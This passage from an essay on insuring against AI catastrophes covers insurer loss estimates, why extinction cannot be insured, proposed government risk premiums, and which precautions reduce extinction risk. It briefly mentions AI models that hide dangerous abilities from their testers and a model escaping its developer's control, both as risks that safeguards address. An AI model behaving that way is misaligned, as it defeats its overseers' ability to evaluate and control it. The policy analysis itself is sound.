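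An insurer would also leave out of its estimate any damage it didn't have to pay for. If policies excluded attacks on the power grid, insurers could correctly report that a month-long blackout caused by an attack would cost them very little. The government would need a separate estimate of the harm to everyone else, or it might mistake a gap in cover for a small risk.

The results would depend on the scenarios too. A 2019 exercise that estimated only pandemic deaths would have missed the cost of lockdowns. Officials could reduce this problem by asking insurers to consider how each disaster would affect customers and suppliers and how governments would respond, though insurers would still miss some possibilities.

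Insurers might respond to a frightening estimate by excluding the risk instead of helping customers prevent it. Customers would then at least know before a disaster that they were uninsured. The exercise would improve reliability more if insurers also had to report which precautions would reduce their losses.

### Why nobody can insure against extinction

Insurance pays people after a loss, and human extinction would leave nobody to pay. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, points out that nobody would be left to sue either. Premiums for extinction cover also wouldn't reflect how dangerous a developer's model was, because an insurer could sell the cover for $1 and never pay a claim, and competition would drive the price towards zero.

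Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters that no commercial insurer can cover. For extinction, the premium would be a tax on risk, since no one would survive to make a claim. The tax could still discourage dangerous projects, and the government could spend the money on safety. But officials would have to estimate the probability of extinction without any past claims to check their estimate against.

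Trout also argues that if smaller catastrophes are correlated with extinction, preventing them should make extinction less likely. But correlation isn't enough, because both risks might rise as AI becomes more capable even if the precautions that prevent smaller catastrophes do nothing to prevent extinction.

Suppose a developer's insurer faces a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion loss, for an expected cost of $100 million a year. Two precautions would each halve that cost. One helps banks switch to backup systems when an AI model fails, and the other detects models that hide dangerous abilities from their testers. Detecting such models is much more likely to reduce the risk of extinction, but each precaution would save the insurer the same $50 million a year. An insurer that could fund only one would help the banks if that were cheaper.

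The argument is strongest where the same safeguard works against disasters of every size. Stopping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon could prevent an attack that kills 100 people or one that kills millions. Preventing a model from escaping its developer's control could also matter at both scales. The argument is weakest for measures that only limit damage, such as backup systems or faster compensation.

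Smaller disasters can also serve as warnings, as Three Mile Island did for the nuclear industry. If insurance made smaller AI disasters rarer without fixing their causes, developers might become overconfident. Insurers could reduce that risk by investigating near misses and sharing the results, instead of waiting for a loss large enough to claim.
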